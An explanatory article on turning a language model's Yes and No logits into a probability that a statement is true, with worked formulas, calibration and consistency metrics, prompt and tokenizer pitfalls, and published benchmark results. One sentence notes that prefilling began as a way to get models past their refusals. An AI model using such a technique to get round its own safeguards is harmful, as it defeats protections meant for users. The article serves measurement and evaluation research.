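# Reading the probability that a statement is true from a language model's Yes and No logits, and using it to measure and train consistency

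## What a Yes/No probability is and what would make it trustworthy

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. When it is asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?", it assigns some likelihood to "Yes" and some to "No" before it writes anything. Comparing the two gives a number between 0 and 1. Engineers use such numbers to flag doubtful claims, to decide which cases a person should look at, and to filter or label data. Researchers also train models on them. All of these uses treat the number as the probability that the statement is true, but it may not match that probability, because it is calculated only from how likely the two answers are as the next piece of text.

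### From logits to a reading

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries. For the next position in the text the network computes one score per token, the token's logit. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes where the scores come from: the network compresses the text so far into a single long vector, every token has a vector of its own, and the logit is the inner product of the two. A logit can be any real number, so a function called the softmax turns the whole list into probabilities:

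P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probability stays the same. A logit of 18 therefore has no meaning alone, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits.

With two answers the formula shrinks. Write y for the logit of "Yes" and n for the logit of "No", leave out every other token, and the probability of "Yes" is

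reading = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)) = 1 / (1 + exp(n − y))

This is the sigmoid function of the gap y − n. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for any question with two permitted answers. If y is 17.9 and n is 15.0, "Yes" is about 18 times as likely as "No", so the reading is about 18/19, or 0.95.

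The Yes/No probability doesn't show how much probability the model gave to other tokens. Over the full vocabulary, "Yes" might have had probability 0.72 and "No" 0.04, with the remaining 0.24 on words such as "True" or "Canberra". The total for the two answers, 0.76, is the answer mass, and the Yes/No probability is 0.72 divided by 0.76, or about 0.95. A model can also write "95%" in its reply. This stated probability is a different measurement, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

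### Three things the number could mean

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show that the right probability for a model to give depends on what the probability is for. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a model has to fill in the result of a toss. If its job is to continue text the way people write it, the right probability for "heads" depends on how often writers report heads, which may well be more than 60 per cent. If its job is to give the answer most likely to be correct, it should give "heads" probability 1. If someone wants to know how likely the coin is to land heads, the right probability is 0.6. The same softmax could produce any of these three numbers.

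For a statement about the world, the Yes/No probability could be how likely the text is to continue with "Yes", how confident the model is that the statement is true, or how often statements like it are true.

The softmax gives the likelihood of text by construction, and a likely continuation is typical but not necessarily correct. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions built around this gap. It uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for wrong answers that are likely because people often write them. The probability of a particular phrase also depends on how the prompt is worded. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a clinical prompt under which "urgent review" gets 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and a rewording that changes them to 0.20 and 0.40. The patient and the combined probability of 0.60 for urgency stay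 the same, but the probability of "urgent review" alone falls by more than half.

Confidence is harder to establish. Some evidence suggests that what a model says can differ from what it has stored. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while a classifier reading its internal activations did no worse than before. Whether this amounts to confidence in the ordinary sense is an open question. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they call the evidence inconclusive and add that the usual experiments might fail to measure these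 degrees of confidence even if they exist.

That leaves frequency, which anyone can check with a pile of statements whose truth they know. It is also what most users are after.

How closely the text likelihood matches the frequency depends a good deal on how the model was trained. A base model has only been through pretraining, which adjusts the network to give high probability to the token that really came next in a huge body of text. The penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of that probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this tends to produce well-matched probabilities. If a model is 70 per cent confident on some class of questions but right on 60 per cent of them, lowering its confidence on that class would reduce the penalty. The argument makes the mild assumption that long training will find such an easy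 improvement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument with calculus. Their measure of mismatch equals the slope of the training loss under a simple rescaling of the probabilities, and that slope is zero at a minimum.

These arguments imply that when a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, "Yes" should follow about 70 per cent of the time in text like the training data. We can read that as a frequency of truth only where the text is mostly right, as the answers printed after quiz questions presumably are. On a popular misconception, the same training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

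Developers then tune the base model on examples of good replies and on human feedback, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a score for each reply steers the training. As Wagner and Abend point out, the score is for a single reply rather than a spread of probabilities, so the best policy is to put all the probability on the top-scoring reply. In practice developers limit this effect by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the base model, but training still pushes a claim that the base model would have put at 0.6 toward a firm "Yes". OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less well after it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and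 found no such figures.

### Measuring the match with truth

This match is called calibration. A set of readings is calibrated if, among the statements given probability p, a fraction p are true. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, for example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stresses that calibration describes groups of predictions and not any single one. We therefore can't say whether 0.95 was the calibrated reading for the Canberra statement.

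The ten readings below are invented. The last column is the squared difference between each reading and the truth, where true is 1 and false is 0.

| Statement | Reading | Truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.95 | true | 0.0025 |
| Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun | 0.90 | true | 0.0100 |
| The chemical symbol for gold is Au | 0.90 | true | 0.0100 |
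| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon to the naked eye | 0.85 | false | 0.7225 |
| Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika | 0.70 | true | 0.0900 |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | 0.65 | false | 0.4225 |
| In botany, a banana is a berry | 0.35 | true | 0.4225 |
| Brazil borders Chile | 0.25 | false | 0.0625 |
| Copper is less dense than aluminium | 0.15 | false | 0.0225 |
| Spiders have six legs | 0.05 | false | 0.0025 |

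Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the readings into bins, takes the gap between the average reading and the fraction of true statements in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the readings. Take five bins of width 0.2. The top bin holds four readings that average 0.90, and three of the four statements are true, a gap of 0.15. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the average is 0.675 and one statement of two is true (0.175). Between 0.2 and 0.4 it is 0.30, again with one of two true (0.20). The bottom bin averages 0.10 with nothing true (0.10), and the middle bin is empty. So

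ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.155

The ECE of the same readings is 0.115 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.315 with ten bins. It is higher with ten because seven of the eight occupied bins hold one statement each. A single statement is either true or false, so its reading can be close to the outcome only if it is near 0 or 1. Brom notes both that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that it is biased upward when bins hold few items. Brom uses 15 bins and many other papers use 10, so an ECE reported without its bins and sample size is of little use.

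The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of the last column, here 1.7675 / 10, or 0.177, and lower is better. The Great Wall alone contributes two fifths of it. Some authors, Brom included, add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so it pays to check the formula before comparing papers. The attraction of the Brier score is that it cannot be gamed. If a statement has probability q of being true and the model gives p, the expected score is

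q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the first term vanishes only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Neither number isolates how well the readings separate true statements from false ones. AUROC does: it is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for guessing. The table has 25 such pairs, and the true statement is ahead in 22 of them, for an AUROC of 0.88. Since only the order matters, halving every reading would leave it at 0.88, although no statement would then get above 0.5. (Many papers compute AUROC over right and wrong answers instead of true and false statements, which is a different quantity.)

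Reporting more than one of these metrics helps catch a model that gives 0.5 to every statement. Half of the ten statements are true, so its ECE is a perfect 0, but its Brier score is 0.25 and its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Plaud and colleagues make the general point that always predicting the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

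*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured P(True), which is read by asking a model whether a proposed answer is true. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the base version of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.043. The tuned version in its normal chat format had an ECE of 0.318, even though tuning had raised the model's accuracy at answering the questions from 73.0 to 74.5 per cent.

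### Consistency is a different property

Unlike everything so far, consistency can be measured without already knowing whether the statements are true, which is its main appeal. Readings on related statements are consistent (many papers say "coherent") if they follow the rules of probability. The simplest case is a negation pair, a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to one. The violation is how far the readings are from satisfying a rule.

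The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave an exact criterion for consistency. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains it, a collection of probabilities is consistent if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them, and a computer can check this using only the readings and the logical relations between the statements. Someone who bets using inconsistent probabilities can be guaranteed to lose money. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and someone uses those readings as fair prices for two tickets, one paying 1 if the claim is true and the other paying 1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost 1.30 and pay exactly 1, so a person who buys both loses 0.30 whether or not the claim is true.

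The model that gives 0.5 to everything passes the negation test perfectly, since its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, but it is still useless. Worse, a model that gave 0.05 to every true statement and 0.95 to every false one would also pass.

Calibration does not guarantee consistency either. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and points out that a calibration test on one form of question does not check the other. If 70 per cent of the claims given 0.7 are true, the test is satisfied whatever probabilities the model gives their negations. A model can even pass the test on both forms and still be inconsistent. Suppose it gives 0.5 to every claim in a set where half are true, but correctly gives every negation a 0 or a 1. It is perfectly calibrated on both the claims and the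 negations, yet the sum for each pair differs from 1 by 0.5. Violations of about 0.3 also occur in practice. On 480 negation pairs, Li and colleagues found that the sums from the open model Qwen3.8-27B differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, mostly because they were too low.

Both lines of work took their present shape in 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) by having models propose answers and then grade them. Burns and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations without labels, penalizing it when its probabilities for a statement and its negation did not sum to 1. Assigning 0.5 to both would avoid this penalty, so they added a second one to discourage probabilities near 0.5.

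## How to take the reading from the logits

Taking a reading from a model's logits involves seven steps:

1. Word the question.
2. Wrap it in the model's chat format.
3. Find the position where the answer token will fall.
4. List every token that counts as "Yes" and every token that counts as "No".
5. Add up the probabilities in each list.
6. Divide the "Yes" total by the sum of the two totals.
7. Record that sum, which is the answer mass.

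The arithmetic is short, but problems tend to arise in the first four steps, where a stray space at the end of the prompt can quadruple the calibration error.

### The question and the place of the answer

Li and colleagues printed their full prompts for Qwen3.8-27B, which are a reasonable pattern to copy. They give the model a short standing instruction to base its answer on the supplied material and follow the answer format exactly. The user's message contains the material, then the question, then "Answer with one word: yes or no." Every yes-or-no question begins "Is it true that". For negations they wrote "Is it true that the label is not X?" because people can take "Is the label not X?" as a leading question. In PubMedQA, one of their datasets, medical research questions are labeled yes, no or maybe. They renamed these labels affirmative, negative and inconclusive to avoid asking whether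 a label is "not no".

Small differences in the prompt's wording can matter, especially for small models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) measured P(True) with two prompts that differed only in their opening sentence, one of which presented the task as an audit. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for telling Qwen2.5 1.5B's right answers from its wrong ones was 0.620 with the audit wording and 0.548 with the other. For the 7B model, the two wordings gave 0.665 and 0.667.

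The next step for a chat model is to apply its chat template, the code that puts a question into the fixed layout of the conversations the model was tuned on. This layout has special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The prompt should end with the marker that opens the model's turn, so that the answer comes next. Many templates add this marker only on request, and without it the most likely next token may be the marker itself. A base model has no chat layout, so its prompt should end with a cue such as "Answer:".

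Even when the logits are read at the right position, the first token may not be an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. The model may open with something else, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may use a valid label as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". The second problem also affects Yes/No questions. For example, "No doubt about it, Canberra is the capital" starts with "No" but means yes.

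Their remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:") and reading the token that follows. Over fourteen multiple-choice benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of all eight models they tried, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. The biggest gain was for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9 to 72.1 per cent. A plain instruction in the prompt raised it almost as much, to 70.2, but on Mistral-Nemo-12B the instruction lowered accuracy from 65.1 to 58.1, while prefilling raised it slightly. Prefilling began as an attack for getting models past their refusals, so a prefilled model may answer a question that it would otherwise have declined.

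The reading also depends on how the prompt handles the space that normally follows "Answer:". Most tokenizers attach this space to the next word. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open models on multiple-choice prompts, comparing prompts that included the space, where the bare letter was read, with prompts that stopped at the colon, where the letter was read with its space. Stopping at the colon gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model and better calibration for most. The ECE of Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.074 to 0.017. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B rose by more than 11 points.

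Researchers still differ on whether to end the prompt with a space. Phalod's prompt does, to stabilize the next token, and so does the prefix that Cappelletti and colleagues used. Counting Yes and No both with and without a leading space keeps the total from missing either form, but it can't undo the effect of an unusual prompt on the model. Ending the prompt at the colon, with no space after it, is the safer default. Right after a chat marker, the reply usually starts on a new line, so the form without a leading space is normal there.

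### The formula, with an example

Write s for a token's logit. The formulas are

Y = log of the sum of exp(s) over all forms of "Yes"

N = log of the sum of exp(s) over all forms of "No"

reading = 1 / (1 + exp(N − Y))

answer mass = (exp(Y) + exp(N)) / (sum of exp(s) over the whole vocabulary)

Phalod uses the first three for "True" and "False". *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, uses an equivalent set for Yes and No and also computes the answer mass. The probabilities of the forms can be added because the next token can be only one of them. Averaging the logits, or keeping only the largest, doesn't give this total. When each list holds a single token, Y and N are the two logits, and the reading reduces to the sigmoid formula given earlier.

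Suppose the model produces these logits, and the exponentials over the whole vocabulary sum to 50:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.40 |
| yes | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.05 |
| No | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.15 |
| no | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.15 |
| everything else | | 12.42 | 0.25 |

The forms of "Yes" total 22.80 and the forms of "No" total 14.78, so the reading is 22.80 / 37.58, or 0.61. The answer mass is 37.58 / 50, or 0.75. Using only the capitalized forms would raise the reading to 20.09 / 27.47, or 0.73, because the lowercase forms have half of the probability for "No" but only about an eighth of the probability for "Yes".

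Some software skips the division. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, part of the LM-Polygraph library for estimating the uncertainty of language models, takes the log-probability of the "True" token alone. Using "Yes" alone in the example would give a probability of 0.40. A low value can mean that the model favours the opposite answer or that it was going to write something else. LM-Polygraph's prompt gives the options as "(A) True" and "(B) False", so the model could well have been going to write the letter A. Papers on P(True) may use different formulas, so it is worth checking which one each paper used before comparing their results.

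The two lists contain every vocabulary entry that equals "yes" or "no" after it is decoded, stripped of spaces and put in lower case. Li and colleagues applied this rule to the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Encoding the word "Yes" and keeping only the first token is risky, because if the tokenizer splits the word, the first piece may also begin many other words. Phalod saves the lists of token numbers with the results so that others can check what counted as an answer.

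It is best to subtract the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials. This avoids overflow without changing the resulting probabilities. For example, exp(12) is already too large for float16, a 16-bit number format that many people use to run models.

### Which answer words, and whether to give examples

"Yes" and "No" suit a question that begins "Is it true that", while "True" and "False" suit P(True). Letters have the advantage that each option is one short token, but "A" is also an English word, and models tend to favour particular letters and positions. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists this bias among the known faults of multiple-choice tests. Anyone who uses letters should ask each question twice, with the options swapped, and average the results.

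There is no good evidence that one pair of words is best for every model. Using the same format throughout matters more, because two working formats can give different readings for the same statement, and a threshold chosen for one may be wrong for the other.

Worked examples in the prompt show the model what form the answer should take. In *Mind the Gap*, five examples raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 63.9 to 65.8 per cent and lowered its ECE from 0.0050 to 0.0037. But examples can also push the model towards a particular answer. Wang and colleagues put a dummy question, with placeholder options and the line "Answer: C", before a set of opinion questions. The first token of Llama 2 70B then favoured C about 85 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent when the prompt only asked for a reply starting with a letter. When they changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C", the choices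 moved towards A and B.

Examples for a Yes/No prompt should include as many true statements as false ones, in mixed order. Base models benefit most from examples, because nothing else shows them the format. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that nearly every tuned model put more probability on the permitted answers than its base version did. For a tuned model with a clear instruction to answer in one word, using no examples is a sensible default.

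### When the answer mass is low

Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.012 and "No" has 0.004. The formula gives a reading of 0.75, although the model would write neither word about 98% of the time. A small change to the prompt could easily reverse this reading.

Low answer mass is more common for some kinds of question than others. In Li and colleagues' experiment the median answer mass was 0.968, but for questions of the form "Is it true that the label is either X or Y?" it was below 0.8 in 29.8 per cent of cases, perhaps because naming two labels leads the model to pick one of them. When they dropped the low-mass readings, the average violation on these questions fell from 0.343 to 0.278, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from those readings. On the plain negation pairs, dropping low-mass readings made almost no difference.

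A workable rule is to choose a cut-off for the total probability on Yes and No before looking at any results, treat readings below it as missing, and report how many of each type of question were below it. Replacing missing readings with 0.5 would wrongly record the model as perfectly uncertain and make negation pairs look consistent. If more than a few per cent of readings fall below the cut-off, it is better to repair the prompt than to lower the cut-off. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a study of consistency in small models, used a cut-off of 0.5 and lost 27 per cent of the sets of related statements for one model, SmolLM3-3B. With losses on that scale, the results describe only the questions that the model answered in the requested form.

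### Interfaces that return only the top few tokens

Anyone running an open model can see every logit. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide them all, so *Mind the Gap* tested only open ones. If an interface returns the most likely tokens with their log-probabilities, the reading is still easy to compute, because a log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. The answer mass is the sum of the listed probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

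Sometimes the tokens an interface returns include forms of only one of the two words. Suppose it returns "Yes" at 0.90, "Sure" at 0.04, "The" at 0.02, "yes" at 0.01 and "It" at 0.01. These probabilities add up to 0.98, so all the forms of "No" together can have at most the remaining 0.02. The two forms of "Yes" add up to 0.91, so the reading is at least 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.02), or 0.978. The value to record is this lower bound. Treating "No" as zero would give a reading of exactly 1, and any later step that takes the logarithm of the odds would fail. If no form of either word appears, there is no reading.

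It also helps to know whether the interface reports probabilities before or after applying the sampling temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would turn a reading of 0.73 into 0.88. Dividing by a temperature fitted to data is also a standard way to correct readings. Li and colleagues took their values before any such adjustment. When they asked the questions for 20 items again, the readings still differed by 0.005 on average, so the third decimal place means little.

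### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning between two special markers before they reply. The first token of the model's turn is then the opening marker, so "Yes" and "No" get almost no probability there. We can either turn the reasoning off or take the reading after it ends. These two readings measure different things, because the second also depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

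Li and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning, which the template for Qwen3.8-27B allows. This takes little compute and gives the model's quick judgement, but a model tuned to reason first may not have a useful quick judgement. Phalod read P(True) without reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small model trained to imitate a reasoning model. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.52 on two datasets, about what guessing would give. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size without that training, reached 0.886 on one of them, a set of hard school science questions. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the missing reasoning caused the low AUROC.

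The alternative is to wait until the model has finished reasoning and read the probability from the first answer token after the closing marker. This usually improves accuracy, but the conclusion is already in the text by then, so the probability mostly shows whether the model will repeat it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models' token probabilities were 3 to 20 per cent higher in the answer than in the reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 70.1 per cent, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.005 to 0.038.

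You can get a better reading by letting the model reason several times, with random sampling, and averaging the readings taken at the end. This estimates the chance that the model finally answers "Yes", which is the average chance of "Yes" over all the chains of reasoning it might write. If seven chains out of ten end with a reading of 0.99 and three with 0.02, the average is 0.70, even though any one of them would have looked nearly certain. Ten full runs per statement may be too many for labelling a large dataset.

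Some code searches the output for the word "True" or "False" and takes its probability there. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, included a version of P(True) that does this among the 34 ways of scoring confidence they tested in models that handle images and text. They note that reasoning models cause difficulties for P(True) methods that weren't designed for them. The search should begin after the marker that closes the reasoning, because the reasoning may contain both words many times.

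### Three failures that the answer mass did not catch

Dragonevskiy took 9,360 readings from each model, using three formats: yes/no in Russian, true/false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Three things went wrong during the work without producing an error message.

In one of them, an option was labeled with a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". The code couldn't distinguish a model choosing that option from a model starting to write the word. The answers came out inverted, with a high answer mass, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run.

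In another, the chat template for a reasoning mode consumed the first answer token, so the code was reading from the wrong place.

The numbered format failed less obviously. Its readings correlated only weakly with those of the other two formats (between about 0.02 and 0.4), and they flipped when an irrelevant passage came before the question, so they didn't mainly measure the model's view of the statement.

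The cut-off of 0.5 on the answer mass caught none of the three failures, because the answer mass measures only how much probability fell on the tokens in the lists, not whether those tokens meant what the programmer assumed. A colliding token may even raise it. Dragonevskiy found the failures by comparing readings of the same statement across formats, where the disagreements were too large to dismiss.

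An even simpler test for inverted answers is to compute the AUROC on about fifty statements, half obviously true and half obviously false. A capable model should score close to 1. A score near 0 means that Yes and No are swapped.

### The first token and the answer the model goes on to write

A reading can pass all these tests and still differ from the model's written answer. Wang and colleagues compared the most likely first token with the full written reply for six tuned models, using a trained classifier to sort the replies. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66.2 per cent of cases for Llama 2 7B and in 13.3 per cent for the 70B version. On MMLU, they differed in 9.0 per cent of cases for Mixtral 8x7B, the lowest rate, and 51.4 per cent for Llama 2 7B, the highest. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0 per cent on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9 per cent by its first tokens.

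Refusals explain a good part of the disagreement between first tokens and written answers. Llama 2 7B declined every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, yet its logits still ranked the four letters. But many disagreements did not involve refusals, and these persisted when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first tokens to changes in the prompt. The two methods were about equally robust only for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

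These were small models by today's standards, choosing among several options. Disagreement fell as the models got larger, so a current model with a one-word Yes/No instruction probably does much better. However, newer evidence suggests that a tuned model's confidence in its first token may have little to do with content. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first tokens of Gemma 4 31B's solutions to school mathematics problems. The tuned version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but forcing it to start with other tokens barely changed its accuracy. The base version's probabilities were much more even and somewhat informative, with accuracy falling from 70 per cent for the most likely first token to 55 per cent for the twentieth.

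A written answer can't replace the reading because it has no probability attached, but it is a good way to check the reading. You can have the model write out its reply to a few hundred statements and count how often it answers No when the reading is above 0.5, or Yes when the reading is below 0.5. If sampling is random, you should expect some contradictions when the reading is near 0.5. Contradictions when the reading is 0.95 suggest that the prompt, the position or the token lists are wrong.

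### Checklist

- Save the exact prompt as the model received it, with the template applied, and the list of token numbers for each answer.
- For a few dozen prompts, print the ten most likely tokens at the position of the reading and look at them.
- Store Y, N and the answer mass for every statement, unrounded.
- Set the cut-off for answer mass in advance, and report what it removes by type of question.
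- Test the final setup on obvious statements, half true and half false.
- Repeat a sample in a second format and compare the readings.
- Compare a sample of readings with the model's written replies.
- State whether the model reasoned first and, if so, how many chains went into each average.

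## How well calibrated the raw readings are

In published tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) of raw readings (those not corrected against known answers) ranges from 0.02 to 0.65. Much of that spread comes from what the developer did to the model after pretraining and from whether the model is judging its own answer or someone else's.

A set of readings can have a low ECE and still be useless, so it helps to compare each Brier score with that of a constant reading. If a fraction r of the statements are true and every statement gets the reading r, the formula given earlier reduces to r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when half are true and 0.1875 when a quarter are. Quite a few of the results below have a higher Brier score than this, which means the readings do worse than giving every statement the same number.

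### The first tests

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt gives a question, a candidate answer labeled "Proposed Answer:", and the line "Is the proposed answer:" with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". It ends with "The proposed answer is:", and the reading is computed from the probabilities the model then assigns to "(A)" and "(B)".

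The first test used human-written answers from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. Each multiple-choice question appeared once with the right option and once with a random wrong option, so half of the proposed answers were true. The 52B model's readings closely matched how often the proposed answers were true, except near 0 and 1, where the readings were too extreme. Calibration improved with model size.

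The models' own answers were harder to judge. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer trivia questions, do arithmetic, complete passages, solve school maths problems and write code, and then asked it about each answer in the same format. Without worked examples, the readings were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. A model's own wrong answer is often harder to reject than a random wrong option because the model had already rated it likely. In line with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

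Twenty worked examples in the prompt fixed much of the problem. They improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the models could already tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree and that the examples taught them how to use the scale. Sampling five answers to the question and listing them before the one under test also helped, presumably because an answer that turns up once in five looks less convincing next to one that turns up three times. The list helped a lot with short answers but less with code and long maths solutions. The examples and the list together gave the best Brier scores on the tasks plotted.

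These results are all for base models. In a quick test, a model trained on human feedback was much worse calibrated, but adjusting a single temperature largely fixed this.

### Small models checking their own answers

Phalod repeated the self-check in 2026 on five small open models, without worked examples. Each model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and then judged whether that answer was correct. The comparison was with answer likelihood, the probability the model gives to the words of its chosen option relative to the other options, averaged per token. This costs nothing extra, so P(True) has to beat it to justify a second run of the model. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, the set of hard school science questions mentioned earlier:

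| Model | Answers right | ECE, answer likelihood | ECE, P(True) | Brier, P(True) | Brier, constant r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.119 | 0.272 | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.166 | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.370 | 0.201 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.080 | 0.538 | 0.492 | 0.201 |

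Phi-2 is the only one of the five models whose P(True) clearly beats the constant, and the only one released without chat tuning. A second wording of the prompt changed the results little, giving 0.080 for Phi-2 and 0.275 for the smaller Qwen model.

Qwen2.5 7B had the best AUROC in the study, yet its Brier score was no better than that of always predicting 0.602. Its readings rank the answers well but are poorly calibrated as probabilities. For some purposes the ranking is enough. Dropping the 20 per cent of answers with the lowest readings cut the model's error rate from 40 to 27 per cent. With a 10 per cent error rate allowed, sorting by the readings kept 46 per cent of the answers, compared with less than 1 per cent when sorting by answer likelihood.

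P(True) did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. The 7B model's ECE rose to 0.351, and TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, so it tended to give wrong answers higher readings than right ones. A simpler score, the total (not average) log-probability of the option's words, reached an AUROC of 0.742 for the 7B model, against 0.667 for P(True).

### What post-training does

Phi-2 differs from the other four models in many ways, so it can't show what tuning does. For that we need the same model before and after. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six such pairs, including the Gemma 3 27B pair described earlier. They proposed each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn, so a quarter of the proposed answers were true and the constant to beat is 0.1875. Each cell gives the ECE and then the Brier score of P(True):

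| Model | Base | Tuned, without chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 / 0.193 | 0.280 / 0.232 | 0.233 / 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 / 0.099 | 0.074 / 0.103 | 0.113 / 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 / 0.173 | 0.227 / 0.219 | 0.214 / 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 / 0.142 | 0.234 / 0.183 | 0.194 / 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 / 0.188 | 0.578 / 0.565 | 0.655 / 0.652 |
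| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 / 0.180 | 0.240 / 0.237 | 0.318 / 0.317 |

Tuning raised the ECE of all six models, from an average of 0.096 to 0.288 with the template. The template itself raised ECE for three models and lowered it for three.

The base version of Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE in the table, but its Brier score is what a constant reading of 0.25 would get, so it probably gave nearly every option about the same low reading. The 27B base version is only slightly better than the constant. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B does much better, with a Brier score of 0.099. Its tuned version is almost as good in plain text (0.103) but much worse inside the chat template (0.183). It is therefore worth spending an hour trying a tuned model without its template, provided there are labelled statements to test it on.

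Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are also well calibrated outside the Yes/No format, as long as they answer at once. They compared how often a model gives an answer with a certain meaning to how often that answer is right. Even base models below a billion parameters were well calibrated, but base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering.

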